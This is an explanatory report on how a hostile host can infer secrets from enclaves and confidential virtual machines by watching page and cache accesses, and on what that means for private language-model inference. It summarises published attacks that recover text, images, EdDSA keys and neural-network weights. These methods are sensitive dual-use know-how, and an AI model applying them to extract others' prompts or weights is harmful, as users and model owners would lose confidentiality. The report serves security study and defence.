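# Page-table attacks on secure enclaves and the confidentiality of AI inference

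## What confidential inference protects and what the host still controls

Confidential inference means running a machine-learning model on someone else's computer while hiding both the users' inputs and the model from the computer's owner. It depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware feature that isolates and encrypts running code and data so that the machine's operating system cannot read them. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or network. A TEE also protects data while it is in use, when a conventional machine holds it in readable form and anyone with administrator rights can copy it.

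Demand for confidential inference has grown as people have started giving language models contracts, source code and medical questions. According to *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft, Meta and Google are building it into production services; Meta uses it to summarize WhatsApp messages. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing the technique, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026).

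Confidential inference involves two kinds of secret, which usually belong to different people. *Privado* (Grover, Tople et al., 2018) gives the example of a company that has trained a model to find disease in radiological images and wants to sell its use to hospitals through a rented cloud. The company wants to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and the hospitals want to protect their scans. Neither wants to have to trust the cloud provider, which runs the host. The host is the operating system or hypervisor (software that runs several virtual machines on one physical machine) outside the TEE. Below, "the host" also means whoever controls that software, whether a dishonest operator or an intruder.

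### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and GPU TEEs

TEEs differ mainly in how much they enclose. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which reached the market in 2015, protect part of a program in an enclave. The developer chooses the sensitive code and data to put inside, and the rest of the program stays outside with the operating system. The enclave's contents are readable only inside the processor package, and the hardware encrypts them on their way to main memory. Early SGX machines typically set aside 128 MB for all enclaves together (Strackx and Piessens, 2017, *The Heisenberg Defense*), which is very little for a language model.

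A confidential virtual machine protects an entire operating system along with its drivers and applications. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's is SEV-SNP. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023), TDX gives each protected machine its own encryption key and clears or isolates the processor's registers and buffers whenever control passes to other software. Existing software needs little change to run in a confidential virtual machine, and memory can reach terabytes. But the user has to trust more code, because any flaw in the operating system is now inside the protected area.

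A GPU TEE is a mode of a graphics processor that isolates the processor's memory from the host and encrypts traffic to and from the processor. NVIDIA sold the first commercial version with its Hopper chips. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that a GPU TEE needs a confidential virtual machine to hold the data before they reach the GPU and to drive the GPU. GPU memory stores the data in plaintext, protected by access control rather than encryption (*CloakLM*, 2026).

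All three kinds offer attestation, a hardware-signed certificate stating which code runs in the TEE. A user's software can check the certificate before it sends anything. A model owner can require the same check before releasing a decryption key. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, a reference design, the weights arrive encrypted, and a key service releases their key into the confidential virtual machine only after attestation succeeds. Attestation identifies the code, but it does not establish that the code protects its secrets from a host that watches how it uses memory.

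### Pages, and why the host has a say in them

A program uses its own memory addresses, which the processor translates into locations in physical memory. To limit the number of translations that must be recorded, the processor translates memory in blocks called pages, usually of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes). With pages of this size, the last twelve bits of an address give the position within the page (2¹² = 4,096) and are unchanged by translation. The remaining bits are the page number, and the page table maps each page number to that page's current location in physical memory.

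Looking up the page table takes time, so the processor keeps recent translations in a small memory called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). While a page's translation is in the TLB, the processor can use the page without consulting the page table. If the processor consults the table and finds the page marked as not accessible, it stops the program and raises a page fault. The operating system then makes the page available, perhaps by fetching it from disk, and resumes the program. Page faults happen all the time on an ordinary computer, without users noticing.

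A TEE leaves page faults to the same software it is supposed to keep out. Strackx and Piessens attribute this to the needs of a shared machine. Protected memory is scarce and several customers want it, so something has to move pages in and out to prevent one enclave from holding all of it. The operating system must also be free to interrupt an enclave at any moment, so that a faulty or malicious one cannot freeze the computer. Cloud operators have further reasons, such as moving a running virtual machine from one physical server to another. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds that leaving memory management outside the TEE also helps security by keeping the trusted part small and simple.

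SGX lets the operating system write the page table, but the hardware checks each translation against records that the operating system cannot alter. The host therefore cannot read an enclave's page or swap it for a different one. It can still make the page unavailable, which causes a fault when the enclave next accesses it. The hardware must then give the host the page's address so that the host can restore it.

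The address that the host receives in a page fault reveals which page the enclave tried to use. In 2015, Yuanzhong Xu, Weidong Cui and Marcus Peinado showed that a host could exploit this deliberately, by controlling page access to learn which pages a protected program touches. They called this the controlled-channel attack. The host can also track page use without causing faults. The processor marks a page-table entry when a program first uses or first writes to the page, and Strackx and Piessens cite attacks in which the host reads those marks without interrupting the enclave. The TLB hides repeated uses of a page, but SGX empties it whenever the processor enters or exits the enclave, so the next use of each page after an interruption is visible again.

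### Two translations in a confidential virtual machine

A virtual machine has its own operating system, which manages the machine's memory as if it were physical. A program's address is therefore translated twice. The guest's page table turns it into a "guest-physical" address, and a second table turns that into a location in the real memory chips.

The guest controls its own page table, and in a confidential virtual machine the host can neither read nor change it. Control of the other table depends on the maker. On AMD's processors it stays with the hypervisor. Intel went further and took the table for private memory out of the hypervisor's hands. A piece of Intel-signed software, the TDX Module, maintains it and carries out only those changes that pass its checks. (A separate table covers memory that the guest deliberately shares with the outside, for instance to exchange network packets.)

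Intel's arrangement stops the host from editing the table at will, but the host still has to manage memory, so the TDX Module accepts requests to make pages temporarily inaccessible. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues found in *TDXRay* that these legitimate requests are enough to observe the guest's page accesses. When the guest touches an inaccessible page, it stops, and the host receives the guest-physical address. This is much the same observation as with SGX, but the host sees a guest-physical page number and cannot look up in the guest's own table which part of which program lies there, so it has to work that out by other means.

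Besides watching pages, the host assigns processor time and devices, and it can interrupt the guest at any time. It also shares the processor's caches with the guest and can watch those too. Caches hold memory in 64-byte units called cache lines. A 4 KiB page contains 64 of them, so a host that can tell which line the guest used can locate the access 64 times more precisely than one that sees only pages. Several of the attacks on inference combine page and cache-line observations. The host can also switch the service off, which no TEE is designed to prevent.

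### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a hosted model about a medical result. The user's software checks the attestation, agrees on an encryption key with the code inside the TEE, and sends the prompt encrypted. A reseller's gateway may relay the message but cannot read it. A small program inside the confidential virtual machine decrypts the prompt, and from this point the text is readable within the TEE.

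The tokenizer is the program that turns text into tokens, the numbered units that a language model reads. A token may be a whole word or a fragment of one. The tokenizer runs on the CPU even in services that use GPUs, because a common method builds tokens by repeatedly merging neighbouring characters and fragments. Each merge depends on the one before, and GPUs are poor at such sequential work. When Lee and colleagues moved the tokenizer to a GPU, it ran about 630 times slower.

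The token numbers then go to the model. In a CPU-only service, the model runs in the same confidential virtual machine, which keeps the weights in its private memory. In a GPU service, the virtual machine encrypts the tokens and weights and places them in a buffer that the host can read but not decrypt. The GPU then fetches them and decrypts them into its protected region. The virtual machine normally sends the weights only once, when the service starts, and they stay in the protected region for later requests.

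Confidential inference is practical both on CPUs alone and with GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters inside the CPU TEEs TDX and SGX, which reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased latency by less than 20%. On NVIDIA's H100 GPU, the throughput loss was 4 to 8%. Researchers have staged some of the most complete attacks on CPU-only services, and those results do not automatically hold when the model runs on a GPU.

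The model works in two stages. During prefill it processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of its answer. During decode it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, adding each to the input for the next, until it emits a token that marks the end. The CPU converts the token numbers back into text, encrypts it with the user's key and sends it out.

| Step | Where it runs | Prompt or reply | Weights |
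|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the prompt | Network, possibly a gateway | Encrypted | Already loaded in the TEE; the copy on disk is encrypted |
| Decryption | CPU, confidential virtual machine | Prompt text in private memory | Not used |
| Tokenization | CPU, confidential virtual machine | Text and token numbers in private memory | Not used |
| Running the model, CPU-only service | CPU, confidential virtual machine | Token numbers and intermediate results in private memory | In private memory |
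| Running the model, GPU service | GPU in its protected mode | Encrypted on the way, plaintext in protected GPU memory | Plaintext in protected GPU memory |
| Conversion to text | CPU, confidential virtual machine | Reply text in private memory | Not used |
| Returning the reply | Network, possibly a gateway | Encrypted | Not used |

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* sketches a design in which one server receives and tokenizes the prompt, encrypts it again and sends it to a separate inference server, where a small trusted loader decrypts it for the accelerator. Prompts are therefore readable in two places and weights in only one. Designs vary, but a GPU service still handles the user's words on a CPU at the start and at the end, and protecting the GPU does not protect those steps.

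### An access pattern leaks only what makes it vary

The host sees the numbers of the pages a program touches, but never their contents. It can learn about the program's data from this sequence only if the data affect which pages the program touches or in what order. Security researchers call a memory access secret-dependent if its address depends on the data to be protected. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a security notice about the paper of the same name, attributes the leak to such accesses and leaves it to software inside the TEE to avoid them.

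Strackx and Piessens illustrate the point with a program that analyses a patient's genome inside an enclave. The program calls a function that adds a description of a disorder to the report only if it finds the mutation for that disorder. The function is on its own page. The host can learn the result without reading any genetic data by making that page unavailable before the analysis starts. A page fault means that the program called the function, so the patient has the mutation. If the program finishes without a fault, the patient does not have it.

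The host also learns the healthy patient's result, even though a defence that watches for suspicious page faults finds none in that run.

The program's memory layout affects what leaks. If the function shares a page with code that runs for every patient, that page faults every time, so the fault reveals nothing about the mutation. This protection is unreliable because the host can watch other points where the program behaves differently for patients with and without the mutation. A program that accessed the same pages in the same order for both would leak nothing through this channel. Programs whose memory accesses look the same regardless of the data are called oblivious.

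A deterministic program with secret input *x* touches a sequence of pages *T*(*x*). A host that sees the sequence *t* learns from it only that the secret is one of the inputs for which *T*(*x*) = *t*. If the program can produce *k* different sequences, a single run reveals at most log₂ *k* bits. An oblivious program has *k* = 1 and reveals zero bits. The genome program has *k* = 2 and reveals at most one bit, but that bit is whether the patient carries the mutation, which is the fact the patient cares about. If one person in a thousand carries the mutation, a run reveals only about 0.01 bits on average, since most people's results were nearly certain beforehand. This average can mislead, because a carrier's result is still fully disclosed.

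Whether the host can tell two sequences of memory accesses apart also depends on how finely it can observe them. Accesses to two table entries on the same page look the same to a host that sees only pages, but a host that also watches the caches can tell them apart unless the entries share a 64-byte cache line.

Large parts of a neural network access the same memory addresses for every prompt, even though the values they compute change. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, and a plain implementation reads every weight in a fixed order regardless of the input. Grover and colleagues found that deep-learning programs consist mostly of such steps, with a few exceptions. One is the ReLU function, max(0, *x*), which replaces negative values with zero. Common libraries implemented it as a conditional that overwrites a value below the threshold and otherwise leaves it alone. Whether the write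 takes place then depends on an intermediate result, which depends on the user's input. Implementing the function so that its memory accesses are identical in both cases removes this leak.

Language models also make some memory accesses that depend on the user's text. A tokenizer looks up pieces of the text in tables, so the text determines which addresses it reads. Some inference programs save time by skipping weights that would contribute nothing for the current token, so their reads depend on the text instead of following a fixed order.

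### The prompt, the reply and the weights

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing, treats input confidentiality and model confidentiality as separate goals. The same distinction applies to page-access leaks, with the reply as a third case, because different steps of the request expose the input, the model and the reply.

The prompt is the most exposed because it enters as text and determines table lookups on the CPU before the model runs. Even a careful implementation leaks some information about it. Lee and colleagues regard its length in bytes as directly observable and propose obscuring it by grouping requests into size classes.

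An attack that recovers prompts from the tokenizer's lookups does not by itself recover replies, because replies do not pass through those lookups. Replies could leak at two other points. The first is when the CPU turns token numbers back into text. It uses each number as an index into a list, so the address it accesses depends on the token. Hornetz and colleagues expect this step to leak but did not test it. The second is the model. Each generated token goes back in as input, so any leak within the model that exposes the prompt's tokens also exposes the reply's, except the last one, which the model never reads back. Jo and colleagues rely on this when they count the sequences that a request exposes.

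In a plain implementation, the values of the weights do not affect which addresses the program uses, so page accesses do not reveal them. They would leak this way only if the program contained a step in which a weight's value changed where it reads or writes. A host may see that the program has reached a certain page of weights, and may infer the model's size or number of layers from the order and number of such pages, but Grover and colleagues assume that the architecture is public anyway. Successful attacks on prompts are not evidence that a host can obtain weights their owner has kept secret. Jo and colleagues assume an attacker who already has a full copy of the base model's weights, which is realistic for a service built on a public model.

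## Experiments on SGX enclaves: text, images and keys

The first published attacks through page accesses extracted data from a font renderer, a spell checker and an image decoder. None of these is an AI program, but the spell checker looks up words in a table in memory, which is close to what a tokenizer does. In *Controlled-Channel Attacks*, Xu, Cui and Peinado chose the three programs because much other software relies on them, and ran them inside two research systems that protect ordinary applications from the operating system. Haven runs Windows applications in an SGX enclave, and InkTag uses a small trusted hypervisor instead of special hardware.

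SGX processors were not yet generally available, so Xu and colleagues ran Haven on an older Intel chip. They did not estimate how SGX would affect speed. Their results on Haven show what leaks, but their timings are not those of a real enclave.

### Text and images from a single run

A side-channel attack infers a secret from the side effects of a computation, such as its timing or its use of shared hardware. Most such attacks are noisy. A program that monitors the processor's caches, for example, also picks up noise from interrupts and other programs. The attacker has to average over many runs, which works only if the victim repeats the same computation on the same secret. Most earlier attacks therefore targeted encryption keys.

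A hostile operating system controls most of these disturbances, and with page faults it doesn't have to guess from timings whether an access took place. Xu and colleagues therefore call the channel deterministic, or "no-noise". One run of the program was enough in all their experiments.

The font renderer FreeType draws a character by carrying out the font's instructions for its shape, so different characters lead it along different paths through its own code. Xu and colleagues found a small set of code pages on which the number of page faults was different for every character. They then had FreeType draw all 39,719 words of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* ten times on each system. The recovered text was identical to the original every time.

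The spell checker Hunspell keeps its dictionary in a hash table, which places each word by a number computed from it. When Hunspell checks a word, it accesses the same data pages in the same order as when it first loaded that word. A host with a copy of the dictionary can record the page sequence for each word during loading and use it to identify the word when Hunspell checks it later. About three quarters of the dictionary's words had a unique page sequence, and more than 95% shared theirs with at most two other words.

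When several words fitted, Xu and colleagues used a statistical model of English to choose the most likely one. They recovered 89% of the book's words exactly on Haven and 90% on InkTag, and another 7% without their prefixes or suffixes. They lost the punctuation and many names and numbers. The "winged fairies of Grimm" became "wine fairy of grill", but most of the surrounding passage is easy to follow.

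The central routine of libjpeg, the image decoder, fits on a single code page and calls no other functions, so the host cannot see its path through the code. But the routine works on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and when a row or column is constant, it takes a shortcut that accesses data pages less often. The number of page faults therefore shows how much detail each block contains, and plotting those numbers gives a picture that resembles an outline drawing. Xu and colleagues tried 18 images, including logos, animals and city views, and could easily identify important features in most of them. The leak came from skipping work that the input made unnecessary, and some inference programs save time in the same general way.

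The attacks slow the program down because each page fault interrupts it. Drawing the book on Haven caused 29 million faults, and decoding one large photograph caused 36 million. Xu and colleagues argued that a user might still not notice, because drawing 5 KB of text, roughly a screenful, took about half a second on Haven under attack, and that delay could pass for ordinary variation in a cloud service.

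In *Leaky Cauldron on the Dark Land*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2017) repeated the two text attacks on a real SGX processor. The attacks worked, but the slowdown was much greater. The two studies used different inputs, so the figures below are only roughly comparable.

| Program and input | Recovered | Slowdown on Haven | Slowdown on InkTag | Slowdown on an SGX processor (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
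| FreeType, text | Every character | 3.7× | 32× | 252× |
| Hunspell, text | About 90% of words exactly | 25× | 100× | 1,215× |
| libjpeg, large colour photograph | Outlines | 210× | 355× | Not tested |
| libjpeg, small greyscale image | Outlines | 12.5× | 203× | Not tested |

The original attack was very accurate on real hardware but hard to hide, because people notice when a service suddenly runs a thousand times slower.

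### Keys from cryptographic libraries

Almost every enclave contains cryptographic code, which it needs to communicate with the outside. This code should be harder to attack than a spell checker, since its developers have spent years removing behaviour that reveals keys through timing or caches. In *Preventing Page Faults from Telling Your Secrets* (2016), Shinde, Chua and colleagues examined 24 routines from two widely used libraries, OpenSSL and Libgcrypt. They could not yet obtain SGX hardware, so they used PodArch, an emulated system similar in concept. Ten routines leaked with both compilers they tried.

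The worst leak was in Libgcrypt's implementation of EdDSA, a method for signing messages. For each signature, the program generates a secret 512-bit number, the session key, and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. The usual method goes through the number's binary digits from the left. At each digit it doubles the running result, and if the digit is 1 it also adds the point. To multiply by 13, which is 1101 in binary, the program does this:

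- For the first 1, it doubles and adds, which gives 1 times the point.
- For the second 1, it doubles and adds, which gives 3 times the point.
- For the 0, it only doubles, which gives 6 times the point.
- For the last 1, it doubles and adds, which gives 13 times the point.

In Libgcrypt, additions and doublings accessed different sequences of pages. The host could therefore see which doublings were followed by an addition and read the session key digit by digit. Anyone with the session key and the finished signature can calculate the signer's long-term private key and forge signatures.

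Shinde and colleagues summarize their results as a leak of 27% of secret bits on average and up to 100% in many cases. The average covers only the routines that leaked, and in the detailed results only EdDSA leaked every bit. RSA, DSA and ElGamal, which share a vulnerable function for raising numbers to a power, leaked about 60%. The other routines, mostly ciphers and hash functions, leaked between 0.8% and 14%.

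Protection against cache attacks did not always prevent page-table attacks. A developer can hide which cache line a program uses by masking the lower bits of the address, but this does not hide the page number, which is in the upper bits.

### Page accesses without page faults

These attacks all relied on page faults, and several groups responded with defences that hid the faults from the operating system. In 2017 Van Bulck, Weichbrodt and colleagues tested whether that was enough in *Telling Your Secrets Without Page Faults*, using a laptop with a real SGX processor and assuming that the host would never see a fault from the enclave. The host could still follow the enclave's page accesses, because translating an address has effects other than page faults.

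One of these effects is that the processor marks page-table entries, and Van Bulck and colleagues confirmed that it does so for enclaves too. The other is that the processor caches page-table entries when it reads them, as it does other data in memory, and the host can detect this from timing. This second route would remain open even if a future processor stopped setting the marks, but it is less precise. An entry takes up 8 bytes and a cache line holds 64 bytes, so the host cannot tell which of the eight entries in a line was read and can only locate an access to within a 32 KiB block.

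Van Bulck and colleagues repeated the attack on EdDSA using both the marks and the cache. With the marks, they recovered all 512 bits of the session key from a single signature. With the cache, they recovered 485 bits and had an indication of where the missing bits belonged.

The experiment also showed how hard it is to write code that doesn't leak. Libgcrypt already had a hardened multiplication routine, which performed the addition for every digit and then either kept or discarded the result. In version 1.6.3 the step that kept the result was conditional, which was enough to reveal the digit. Version 1.7.5 fixed this, but neither version marked the session key as sensitive, so the library used the unprotected routine when it signed messages. Van Bulck and colleagues supplied a fix, which the maintainers adopted in version 1.7.7.

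Hiding page faults is therefore not a sufficient defence. T-SGX, for example, hides faults from the operating system and stops the enclave if the same small block of code fails too many times in a row. The new attacks stayed below that limit, but they still had to interrupt the enclave often to empty the TLB. Recovering one session key took 40,000 to 60,000 interruptions with the marks and about 130,000 with the caches. Van Bulck and colleagues accepted that a defence that monitored for unusual interruption rates would probably detect the attacks.

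Wang and colleagues weakened that defence too. By measuring how long the program took to get from one page to another, they recovered an EdDSA key with about 1,300 interruptions, against 71,000 for the page-fault attack. The program receives thousands of interruptions even when nobody is attacking it. Their quieter methods were less accurate. One slowed FreeType by only 16% but recovered 72% of the words, whereas the page-fault attack had recovered all of them. Another forced no interruptions and identified the exact set of pages that Hunspell used for 88 of 100 words.

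An oblivious program would reveal nothing through the marks or the cached entries, but it could still leak information if its running time varied with the secret.

### What the host has to know, and what a page conceals

In all four studies, the attacker fully controls the operating system, knows exactly which program is running, and has studied a copy of it beforehand to learn how its page accesses depend on the input. Xu and colleagues did much of this analysis by hand for each program. Source code makes the analysis easier, but Wang and colleagues needed only the compiled program.

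Keeping the code secret would make an attack harder, but it is a poor fit for a confidential service, because attestation means little to users who cannot find out what the attested code does. Loading the program at a random address offers little protection. In tests on ordinary Windows, Xu and colleagues correctly identified every program module from its first two page faults.

Two functions on the same page look alike to the host, but an attacker can often tell them apart by the other pages the program accesses. Xu and colleagues found that a sequence of two or three pages was usually enough to identify a particular function call. Programs also move between pages often. Shinde and colleagues found that about one access in ten crossed a page boundary in a sample of standard Linux tools.

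When two words produce the same page accesses in the same context, page numbers alone cannot distinguish them, so the Hunspell attack had to use a model of English to choose between them. Wang and colleagues observed the caches and memory chips together, which let them distinguish accesses at a granularity of 64 bytes.

### Intel's position and the researchers' reply

Intel (2015), in slides on SGX from June of that year, acknowledged that "SGX does not defend against" an attacker who gathers information on power use, cache misses, branch timing and the pages a program accesses. Intel also cited Xu and colleagues and presented a prototype tool to help developers find weak points in their own code. The developer marks a variable as secret, and the tool traces which branches and memory accesses depend on it. The tool covers only the paths the program takes during the test, so a clean result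 doesn't prove that the program is safe.

A year later, Intel (2016) gave more specific advice in its guide for SGX developers. It acknowledged that an attacker can see which pages an enclave uses, and recommended placing sensitive code and data entirely within a single page and using cryptographic software that resists side channels. According to the reference manual for Intel's SGX development kit, SGX "is not designed to handle side channel attacks", and protection against them is up to the developer.

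Researchers replied that most developers could not follow this advice. Strackx and Piessens called it "very hard to enforce in practice" and pointed out that even hardened cryptographic libraries leaked. Wang and colleagues showed that even if developers follow the single-page rule, an attacker can still distinguish two operations on the same page if they take different amounts of time or use different cache lines.

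The task is even larger for ordinary applications, because a key is a short string that a few functions handle, whereas the text in a word processor or the pixels in an image pass through most of the program. Xu and colleagues thought that just identifying all the sensitive data might require an exhaustive analysis. Shinde and colleagues considered applying their defence to FreeType, Hunspell and libjpeg, and concluded that the preparation alone would make the programs unacceptably slow.

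Much of this disagreement is about what SGX is for. Xu and colleagues accepted that Intel's approach was probably adequate for small security programs written by specialists, which they took to be the original purpose of SGX. The approach works much less well when a customer moves a large existing application into an enclave, as Haven was designed to allow. Confidential virtual machines are designed to hold even more existing software, and an inference service that runs such software in one inherits any secret-dependent memory accesses in its libraries.

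Intel's advice has some support in the data, because the routines in which Shinde and colleagues found no leak were those whose sensitive accesses stayed within one page. But whether accesses stay within one page can be a matter of luck. The cipher AES looks up values in tables of 256 entries. When Shinde and colleagues compiled Libgcrypt with GCC, a common compiler, two of these tables crossed a page boundary, with 28 entries on one side and 228 on the other. A lookup on the smaller side narrows the possibilities from 256 to 28, which gives the host log₂(256/28), or about 3.2 bits. A lookup on the larger side gives less than 0.2 bits. The first round of encryption makes eight lookups in these two tables. If all eight fall on the smaller side, the host learns about 25 bits of the key, the figure Shinde and colleagues report.

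With another compiler, LLVM, the page boundary fell in the middle of the tables, so each lookup leaked one bit, for a total of 8. OpenSSL's versions of AES, RSA and DSA leaked nothing, although Libgcrypt's versions of all three did. The host could observe pages equally well in every case, but what it learned depended on how the program was written and compiled. A leak in a spell checker is therefore weak evidence about whether a neural network would leak, even on the same processor.

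## Experiments on recovering model weights

Neural network weights are harder to recover from page accesses than text or keys, because most of the program handles every weight the same way, whatever its value. The most direct evidence that weights can leak comes from *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025), which describes recovering the first layer of a small network running in an SGX enclave. The network had 11 inputs and predicted insurance costs.

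### Why matrix multiplication hides the weights

Each neuron in a layer multiplies the layer's inputs by its own weights and adds the results:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

The *x* values are the inputs, the *w* values are the weights, and *b* is a learned constant called the bias. A whole layer of such sums is a matrix multiplication. A plain ("dense") implementation stores the weights one neuron after another and reads them in that order. If each weight takes up 4 bytes, weight *j* of neuron *i* is at this address:

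start of the matrix + 4 × [*n* × (*i* − 1) + (*j* − 1)]

A weight's address depends on its position and on the number of inputs, but not on its value. If the owner changed a weight from 0.3 to −7, the program would still read the same addresses in the same order. All networks of the same shape therefore produce the same page sequence. Watching cache lines instead of pages would not reveal the values either.

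Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) also argue in *HyperTheft* that modern networks run as matrix operations with constant data and control flow, which defeats most side channels aimed at the processor.

The argument holds only if the program reads everything in a fixed order. A program that skipped weights equal to zero would reveal where the zeros are. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes an attack on custom image-recognition chips that used memory accesses to recover both a network's structure and its weights, although the memory was encrypted. Even with encrypted memory, then, whether weights leak through addresses depends on how the particular program or chip uses memory.

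Some other kinds of model lack this protection. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of comparisons, such as whether a patient is over 50, and each result determines which comparison comes next. The model's values therefore directly affect which path the program takes. In *TrEEStealer*, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) extracted complete decision trees from both Intel SGX and AMD SEV by sending queries and observing which branch the program took at each comparison. They found the weakness in three widely used libraries.

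### How an activation function reveals a weight

After computing its sum *s*, each neuron in a neural network applies an activation function, which lets the network represent nonlinear relationships. Many activation functions use the exponential eˢ, which mathematical libraries calculate with shortcuts. For example, if *s* is above about 88.72, the result is too large for a 32-bit number, so the exponential function returns early. The version in Intel's library for SGX enclaves can return in 11 different ways, depending on *s*.

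An attacker could not tell from page numbers alone which way the function returned, because its code can fit on a single page. Spielman and colleagues therefore used SGX-Step, an open-source research tool that single-steps an enclave, interrupting it after every instruction. They could then count the instructions the program executed on each page. The early return for large values took only 17 instructions, far fewer than a normal calculation.

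From the count, the host can determine whether *s* is above or below the threshold. If the host also chooses the inputs, it can find *s* by searching for the input at which the function's behaviour changes. In the paper's example, which has one weight and no bias, a change at an input of 3.2164 means the weight is 88.72168 / 3.2164, or about 27.58. A neuron with 11 weights and a bias has 12 unknowns, so the attacker needs 12 such equations.

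Each run of the network gives the answer to one yes-or-no question about where the change lies. A well-chosen question halves the remaining range, so 20 runs can narrow it by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, which can yield a precise number.

In this attack, the activation function leaks information about the result of multiplying the weights by the inputs, while the multiplication itself leaks nothing. An attacker who knows the inputs can use this leak to learn about the weights. Grover and colleagues instead used it to learn about unknown inputs. From the memory accesses of ReLU functions, they predicted what an image showed with 97% accuracy for handwritten digits and 71% for small colour photographs, compared with 99% and 79% for the networks themselves.

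### Results for the first layer

The insurance network's first layer had 100 neurons, with 1,100 weights and 100 biases. The other two layers had 10 neurons and one neuron, so the first layer held 54% of the network's 2,221 parameters. Spielman and colleagues obtained values for all 1,200 parameters in the first layer.

They give the number of runs as *P* × *N* × *S*, where *P* is the number of unknowns per neuron, *N* the number of neurons and *S* the number of search steps. For this layer, 20 steps require 12 × 100 × 20 = 24,000 runs, and the full search of 55 steps requires 66,000. Both totals exclude a smaller number of preparatory runs. A sample log shows 1,439 runs in 953 seconds. At that rate, the shorter search would take about four and a half hours and the longer one about twelve.

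| Search steps per parameter | Runs for the layer | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18,000 | 27% | 15,604% |
| 20 | 24,000 | 0.8% | 450% |
| 25 | 30,000 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 30 | 36,000 | 0.04% | 15% |
| 55 | 66,000 | 0.04% | 15% |

The paper lists these errors without a unit. They are converted to percentages here on the assumption that they are fractions of the true value, which fits the paper's statement that the average error falls below 1% at about 20 steps.

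Some errors were much larger than that average. After 20 steps, at least one parameter was still wrong by several times its own size, and even the full search left one wrong by 15%. Spielman and colleagues suspect a loss of numerical precision, particularly for neurons with very small weights. Collecting three extra equations per neuron reduced the largest error by 28% at 25 steps but required a quarter more runs.

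The paper claims more than five correct decimal places for every weight and bias in its introduction, but three or more in its results section. In the sample output for one neuron, all 11 weights match the true values to within 0.00000003 and the bias to within about 0.0000014, which fits the claim of more than five. But the largest errors in the table show that the attack recovered some parameters much less accurately, so "three or more" is the safer figure.

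The attacker has the powers assumed in the earlier SGX attacks, and also knows the network's layout and can feed it any numbers. It does not need to see the network's answers, which is an advantage over earlier model-stealing methods. Those methods train a copy on a model's answers and, according to Spielman and colleagues, need detailed output probabilities and about 100 queries per parameter. The comparison is loose because those methods targeted networks that classify inputs, whereas the insurance network predicts an amount.

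### Deeper layers

An attacker can choose the inputs to the first layer, but the second layer receives only what the first produces. Even an attacker who has recovered the first layer's weights may find that no input produces the output they need. The sigmoid function, for example, outputs only numbers between 0 and 1, so the next layer's sums may never come near a threshold such as 88.72. The exponential function has other thresholds close to zero, but they are harder to find, and whether a sum can reach them depends on the weights.

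Spielman and colleagues tested this on a second, smaller network trained to multiply two numbers. It had layers of 4, 8 and 1 neurons, with 61 parameters. This time they used a leak in TensorFlow Lite's own sigmoid code, which takes shortcuts for very large and very small sums. They recovered the 12 parameters of the first layer with an average error of about 0.004% after 30 steps and 0.003% from 35 steps onward.

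In the second layer, the researchers collected 35 equations for the first neuron, which has only five unknowns. But the function behaves the same way for positive and negative sums near zero, so the equations lacked signs and could not be solved conclusively. The paper's abstract reports "partial recovery of parameters from deeper layers", but the experiment only constrained those parameters and did not confirm any of their values.

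### The same weakness in other libraries

Spielman and colleagues examined activation functions in several machine-learning libraries to find out how common the problem is. They traced each function down to its underlying mathematical code and checked whether the execution path depended on the input. Softmax, in the last column, turns a list of numbers into probabilities.

| Library and setting | ReLU | Exponential | Sigmoid | Softmax |
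|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Lite Micro in SGX, compiler optimization off | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite Micro in SGX, default optimization | Safe | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite Micro with the standard Linux library | Safe | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite | Safe | Leaks | Safe | Safe |
| TensorFlow on a CPU | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| PyTorch | Safe | Not applicable | Leaks | Safe on some processors |

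"Safe" here means only that the function's memory accesses do not depend on its input. The time it takes still might.

Twelve of the 23 combinations leak, but ten of those are in TensorFlow Lite Micro, a version for microcontrollers that Spielman and colleagues chose because it fits easily into an enclave. The full-size libraries leak much less often. One entry in the table is doubtful. Spielman and colleagues mark TensorFlow's exponential as safe, but they also write that it calls the standard Linux library directly, and they describe that library's exponential as highly input-dependent.

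The safe results are mostly a by-product of optimizing for speed. Fast libraries use vector instructions, which process several numbers at once and work best without branches. PyTorch's softmax is safe only where the processor supports such instructions, and an SGX enclave usually has to rely on the untrusted host for that information. Whether ReLU in TensorFlow Lite Micro is safe depends on a compiler setting. Spielman and colleagues conclude that machine-learning libraries need the deliberate hardening that cryptographic libraries have received. That work has been slow for cryptographic libraries, which suggests it will be slow for machine-learning libraries too.

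### The distance to a language model

The experiment recovered 1,200 parameters. A small language model such as the smallest Llama 2 has 7 billion, almost 6 million times as many. *Kraken* (2026), a study of attacks that use electromagnetic emissions, puts the largest models at up to trillions. At 20 runs per parameter, recovering 7 billion parameters would take 140 billion runs. That would be enough only if every layer were as exposed as the first layer of the insurance network, which the second experiment contradicts.

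Each run would also take far longer on a language model. In *DNN Latency Sequencing*, Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) single-stepped small image-recognition networks in SGX and collected an average of about 4 million measurements per run. A language model executes vastly more instructions for every token.

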